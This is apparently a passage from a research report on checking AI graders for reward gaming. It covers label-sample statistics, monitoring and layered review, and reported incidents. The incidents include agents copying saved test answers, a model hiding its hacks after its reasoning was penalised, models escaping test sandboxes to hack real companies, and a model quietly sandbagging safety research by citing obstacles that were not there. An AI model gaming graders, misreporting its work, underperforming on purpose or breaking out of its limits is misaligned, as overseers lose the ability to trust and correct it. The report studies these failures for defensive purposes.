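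Landesberg and Narayan attribute the last result to a model's preference for its own work. GPT-4o-mini's programs were also correct less often than GPT-4o's (80.9% vs. 87.4%). That gap is as large as the residual, so the calibrated judge gave the weaker model an average score at least as high as the stronger model's. A judge that couldn't recognise the additional mistakes would produce the same result even without such a preference.

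### How many labels the test needs

The number of labels depends on the smallest shift that the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

7.85 × (standard deviation of the residuals)² / d²

labels. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Average shift | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 13 |
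| 0.10 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 3,100 |

The misleading policy was therefore easy to detect, and so is the policy in the stale-calibration example. A curve fitted before optimisation would predict an average quality of 0.78 (0.91 for answers that pass and 0.19 for answers that fail), but the true average is 0.60. An audit with about 50 labels would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

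Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. With a standard deviation of 0.4, an audit can reliably detect a shift of about 0.16 with 50 labels and about 0.08 with 200. Many developers would care about improvements smaller than 0.08.

### What a passed test leaves open

A policy can pass even when the calibration doesn't hold, if the sample is too small to reveal the failure. With 20 labels, a shift of 0.10 would usually go unnoticed. A certificate should therefore require every amount of overrating within the confidence interval for the average residual to be below the permitted amount. If the true shift is zero, about 400 labels give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the judge overrates the policy by less than 0.05.

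An average can also hide rare exploits. If one output in a thousand scores 1 but deserves 0, and the predictions are otherwise right on average, the average residual is −0.001. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting that shift would take more than a million labels. Counting exploits directly takes about 3,000 by the earlier calculation.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out too. Suppose every answer has a true quality of 0.5, but the judge gives 0.7 to the half that sound confident and 0.3 to the rest. The average residual is zero, so the policy passes. Best-of-4 sampling returns a confident answer whenever at least one of the four sounds confident, which happens 94% of the time. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.675, although the answers are no better. The test result therefore applies only to the policy that produced the labelled answers, not to one that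 developers obtain by optimising it further.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the answers into ten bands by score and testing each band separately, which would expose the errors in this example. But each band needs its own labels, and errors can still cancel within a band.

### Reusing the base policy's outputs

Developers sometimes reuse the base policy's graded answers instead of generating and grading new ones. They weight each answer's grade by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, then use the weighted average to estimate the new policy's quality. The estimate has the coverage problem described earlier, because it contains no information about answers that the base policy never produced.

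In the chatbot experiment, a few answers initially had almost all the weight. After Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision) rose from under 1% of the sample to over 80% for the three policies that differed from the base model. This looked like an improvement, but the estimates put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing.

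They therefore propose measuring coverage directly. They take the 90% of the new policy's answers that are most typical of it, judged by the average probability it gives to each token, and calculate what share of the base policy's answers fall within the same range. If the share is below 70%, they advise generating new answers. The share was 80% for the clone, but only 49% for the changed prompt, 26% for the misleading policy and 19% for the larger model. The probabilities were also unreliable, which may explain part of the failure. Before smoothing, the clone had an effective sample size of 26% when it should have had 100%.

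A high share would not rule out gaming, since exploits could lie among the least typical tenth of the new policy's answers. A judge score outside the labelled sample's range is another warning sign. If the highest labelled score is 0.90, isotonic regression predicts the same quality for a score of 0.99 as for 0.90, although no labelled answers score above 0.90. Optimisation pushes outputs into that unlabelled part of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan refuse to report absolute scores when more than 5% of a policy's answers fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at its ends.

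### Choosing which outputs to label

Random sampling uses many labels on answers that are almost certainly right. Choi and colleagues instead group answers by the model's reported confidence, label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. Suppose 9,000 answers have high confidence and 1,000 have low confidence, and experts label 100 from each group. If 95% of the first sample and 40% of the second are right, the estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. Pooling the 200 labels without weighting would give 67.5%.

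This estimate is valid even if the confidence statements are inaccurate, and they make it more precise if they separate answers with different error rates. All eight models in the MMMU-Pro test were overconfident on average, one of them by 60 points, but their confidence could still be used to form the groups.

When developers group answers by confidence, the error of the accuracy estimate depends on how they divide the labels among the groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 points when each group received the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups received more. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence saved about a fifth of the labels when larger groups received more, but wasted many when every group received the same number.

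Developers can label more of the answers that are likely to be exploits without biasing the overall estimate, as long as they choose answers at random within each group, label some from every group, and weight the results correctly.

### Errors in the trusted labels

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct, but the labels sometimes come from another model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, they came from GPT-5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 directories of code. People had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those people had labelled the other 39, so most of the measured agreement was between models. The paper lists this as a limitation and adds that all its agents and judges came from a single model family.

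Human labels can be wrong as well, and their errors matter more as policies improve. Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly, and the answer key wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers. The measured accuracy is then about 97%, and two thirds of the apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Developers can ask another expert to check each answer marked wrong, but checking only those can only raise the score, so they also need to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

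Trusted labels are harder to get for an optimised policy, because the features that fool the judge may also fool the person labelling the answers. In the stale-calibration example, suppose the experts labelling the optimised policy's answers accept every wrong answer that the judge passes. They would put the policy's accuracy at 84% instead of 60%, and the transport test would suggest that the old calibration had been too harsh. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had only a few minutes per answer, were more likely to accept wrong answers after the policy was trained. An audit of an optimised policy therefore needs labellers with more time, better tools or more expertise than the people whose judgements trained the grader.

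## Evidence from real training runs and evaluations

Companies that train and test large models seldom have trusted labels for every version of a policy. They learn about gaming mostly from accidents, monitoring, and searches of old records after something has gone wrong. These cases involve systems much closer to deployed ones than those in most of the experiments described so far, but they rarely include a reliable count of how often gaming occurred.

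### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of gaming, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for it in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

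During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. Solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The table combines these figures for a run that starts with 100 hacks, assuming that the number of hacks also rose by 26%.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
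| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 | +310% |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |

A developer who counted hacking-related terms would have concluded that gaming had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. Even a perfect count of the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a decline. Fewer detections are evidence of less gaming only if the chance of detecting each hack stays the same, and here the number of terms per hack fell by 69%.

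Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and in that run the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout. The penalty is therefore the most likely reason for the model's silence about hacks. It may not have caused the extra hacking, since training on gameable tasks can produce that by itself.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised against strong optimisation pressure on reasoning because it can teach a model to hide its intent, as happened in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Google's policy, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to repair its training environments, but exploits that the monitors miss can remain.

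Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs with open models in which adding a KL penalty led a model to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This may be because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the base policy would have written.

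Researchers can reliably count the hacks that a model's reasoning doesn't reveal if they plant the exploits themselves. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues put hints pointing to wrong answers in their prompts, then rewarded those answers in training. After ordinary training, 88% of the model's responses were unrevealed hacks, compared with 6% when the researchers had first taught the model to acknowledge the influence of hints. By the end of training, the model taught this way acknowledged that influence 94% of the time. Developers can't calculate these percentages if they don't know what the exploits are.

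### A judge inside a self-improving agent

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports on several months of running self-improving systems, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and the system keeps the version that scores best. The agents reviewed contracts and legal documents, and a separate system tuned a judge of code quality. The report lists 11 ways the scores went wrong.

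One case was gaming of a learned grader in the strict sense. The grader compared the agent's explanations with a reference explanation and favoured certain keywords. The optimiser exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with a preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

In another example, agents found saved files from earlier tests, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. With the files and the agents' tools removed, the pass rate fell to 68.1% (32 cases), though some of the drop may have come from losing the tools. One case had a mistake in its answer key that required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation. No honest agent could have passed it, so passing it revealed the cheating. One agent had also written in its reasoning that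 it would output the exact expected text.

Two other failures came from faults in the software or labels around a judge, not from gaming its opinions. In the first, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the judge's original scores, and the system selected the broken version. In the second, a software bug reversed some of the human labels. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from an agent's instructions, because following them produced answers that the faulty labels marked wrong. Certifying the judge alone would not have prevented either failure, because the certificate would have had to assume that the surrounding software and the labels were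 correct.

The evidence on how to improve a judge is weaker. After four rounds of rewriting the code judge's rubric, its agreement with the reference scores fell from 25 of 54 code directories to 23. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number to 28. The report treats this as its most effective change, but the gain over the original judge was only three directories, measured in a single run.

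The same judge agreed with 80% of the scores on the 15 directories used to tune it and 51.9% on all 54. If the 15 are among the 54, it agreed with about 41% of the scores on the others. The report attributes the drop to overfitting. Another explanation is that people had scored the 15 and a model had scored the rest, and the judge may have disagreed with that model.

These cases show that such failures happen in working systems, but not how often, because the report describes problems that came up during other work, in test sets of 9 to 100 cases.

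### Hand grading and benchmark scores

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

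IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

Gaming is one possible explanation for the disagreement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi considers Astra very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If OpenAI trained Astra against such graders, the model may have learned to look better than it is.

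The gap could also arise without gaming. Benchmark problems often have definite answers, whereas Epoch's research tasks required judgement about what mattered. Epoch found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model may be worse at these things because it had less practice at them in training. The tasks also came from a single organisation, whose preferences may suit one model's style.

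Epoch's comparison can't separate these explanations, because both the tasks and the grading method differ between the index and the hand-graded work. A better test would have an AI judge grade the same outputs that people graded. If the judge rated Astra's work as highly as Fable's, it would be overrating Astra relative to Fable. If it also found a gap of about 17 points, the benchmark tasks would be the more likely reason for the tie. Even if the judge did overrate Astra, that would not prove that training against graders was the cause, since judges can prefer a style that nobody optimised to please them.

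Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is more direct evidence about models as graders. The judge in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that seemed to favour its own programs may only have missed their mistakes, and the same could be true here. Either way, a developer who used such a model to decide whether AI work had surpassed human work would get the wrong answer. If the same model supplied training rewards, another policy could learn its weaknesses from them.

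### Published figures and the five parts of a certificate

Some published figures look like what a certificate would need. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports reward-hacking rates that the security company Gray Swan measured across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Several other companies' models were above 10%.

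Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. Over 20 independent opportunities, an agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% has a 15% chance of cheating at least once, and one with a rate of 4.1% has a 57% chance.

These rates measure how much the named models gamed the tests, but they extend to ordinary use only if the scenarios resemble it. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents meet, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat in up to 11% of situations at 95% confidence, however many times the tester ran each scenario.

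Developers also publish results graded by a model. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a description of one such check on the Anthropic model of that name. A model examined 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberately poor performance. The transcripts came from both the finished model and partly trained versions.

If such a check finds nothing and the grader never misses a case, the rate across the whole mixture is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If only a quarter of the transcripts came from the finished model, the upper limit for that model alone is 1.2%. If the grader also misses half of all cases, that limit rises to 2.4%.

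A monitor can realistically miss half of the violations it looks for. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing violations when it saw only the earlier model's actions, and 51% when it also saw that model's full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong, but OpenAI's system card gives no reason for the increase. The card also omits the number of records, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

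AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, but it could not easily test this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The published miss rates therefore apply to one monitor watching one policy in one simulation. They would be more useful for certification if OpenAI also published the rates for monitors from other developers.

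A company can also make a weak result look better by choosing what to compare it with. thezvi criticises Google for comparing Gemini 4 Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. A certificate avoids this problem if its author fixes the bound and the comparison before seeing the results.

### Cases that nobody was counting

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Anthropic then searched its own records and found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet. In three of them, its models had hacked into real companies.

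Before that search, Anthropic had counted no such incidents, though the hacking had already happened. The search found three in 141,006 runs, or about 0.002%, but this is hard to treat as a rate because many of those runs may have given the model no reason to leave the test, and the search could have missed cases. By September, the company had disclosed four incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

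Long records make searches like this harder. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* describes a cybersecurity test in which a model produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning in one attempt. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 5,000 hours to read it. Developers have to use another model for most of the reading, and that model's errors affect the count.

A comparison group can reveal behaviour that monitoring misses. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when doing AI safety research. The company's monitors had not flagged most of these sessions. As thezvi describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading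 criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the capabilities tasks.

Deliberately doing poor work lowers the score, so it is not gaming. The model's poor work may not have been strategic either. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the model did poor work instead of openly refusing tasks it judged dubious. The same design could still detect gaming if a developer kept the task fixed and varied only whether the policy could see how its work would be graded.

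In an Anthropic study of August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model readily hacked tests but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on ungraded tasks, where it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, it sometimes did things it had otherwise refused to do. An audit without a visible grader would have given this model the same result as the ordinary one.

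Deliberately training a bad version of a model is expensive, and developers seldom do it for a model they intend to release. They usually have one production run and no comparison run that differs only in its grader. If the finished model games its tests, they can't easily tell whether the grader, the tasks or something in the earlier training caused this.

### An outside review of the evidence

A developer can ask another organisation to judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had called this risk very low in February. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's argument in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment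 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

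The distinction matters because an argument based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, while one based on well-tested safeguards might carry over to the next model. A reader who saw only the shared conclusion would not know that METR had accepted it because of limited capability, a reason that may soon no longer hold.

Outside reviewers can also see evidence that the public can't. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the October review, withheld examples led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to such evidence is a good reason to have outside reviews, but other researchers can't check the reviewer's reasoning when the evidence is withheld. According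 to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the published version of another METR report, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, omitted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument relied on staff surveys, whose answers are hard to calibrate, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A reviewer of a grader's certificate should likewise ask whether the labels measure the right quality and whether the policy class leaves out something likely, such as agents that share files.

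### Managing gaming through institutions

Some developers argue that because every judge makes errors, the practical aim should be to limit the damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes this for self-improving agents. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes changes, a third reviews the proposals, and a coordinating agent applies them. Fixed rules can also reject a change, and the reviewing model cannot override them. The system then tests every accepted change and reverses it if performance drops. Test sets include cases that are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

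Some layers of this approach work even against exploits nobody predicted. An agent with no file access can't copy saved answers, however it might have found them. An impossible test case can expose leaked answers regardless of how they leaked.

Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that made performance worse, in one case reducing a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The layers caught real mistakes, but the 13 are again only the caught cases, and nobody ran the same optimisation without the layers for comparison.

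A developer can also give agents an alternative to gaming, such as the option to report a faulty test, which Vaid's agents had. To reward accurate reports, the developer could ask the agent for the probability p that a reviewer will uphold its complaint, then subtract (p − 1)² from its reward if the reviewer upholds the complaint and p² if not. For a complaint with a 20% chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.16 if the agent reports 20% and 0.65 if it reports 90%. This discourages exaggeration, but the agent could still learn to write complaints that mislead the reviewer.

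As with ensembles of graders, adding layers of review helps much less when the layers share errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of exploits. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of exploits get past all three. If instead 10% of exploits fool all three, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest, each still misses 20% overall, but 10.1% get past all three. Optimisation makes this worse, because only the exploits that pass every layer still earn a reward.

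The policy can also learn from the layers how to get past them. When the reviewing model in the case report rejects a change, the optimiser receives its objections and may try again, up to three times. A version accepted on the third attempt may be a better change or just better at satisfying that reviewer. The report acknowledges this risk and adds that fixed rules catch only what the people who wrote them thought to include.

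thezvi makes a broader objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. If a model will break rules whenever that helps it finish a task, catching each attempt is not a lasting solution, because the model's attempts improve as its capabilities grow. Developers can use incidents to find and correct the underlying cause, but repeatedly patching the latest symptom lets the danger build up. On this view, layers are useful as a second line of defence and harmful if they persuade a company to keep training a policy that it has reason to distrust.

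Institutions can also fail to run their safeguards. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on its contractors' chats, so the filters' measured accuracy was irrelevant to those chats. A certificate that assumed the filters were running would also have been wrong, but it would have stated that assumption, so someone could have checked it.

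The institutional view is strongest when a rule removes an opportunity for gaming, such as by denying an agent access to the answer files. When a safeguard relies on another model's judgement, its value depends on how often that model misses exploits and whether other safeguards miss the same ones. Developers then need the same kind of evidence about the reviewing model that they lacked for the original grader.
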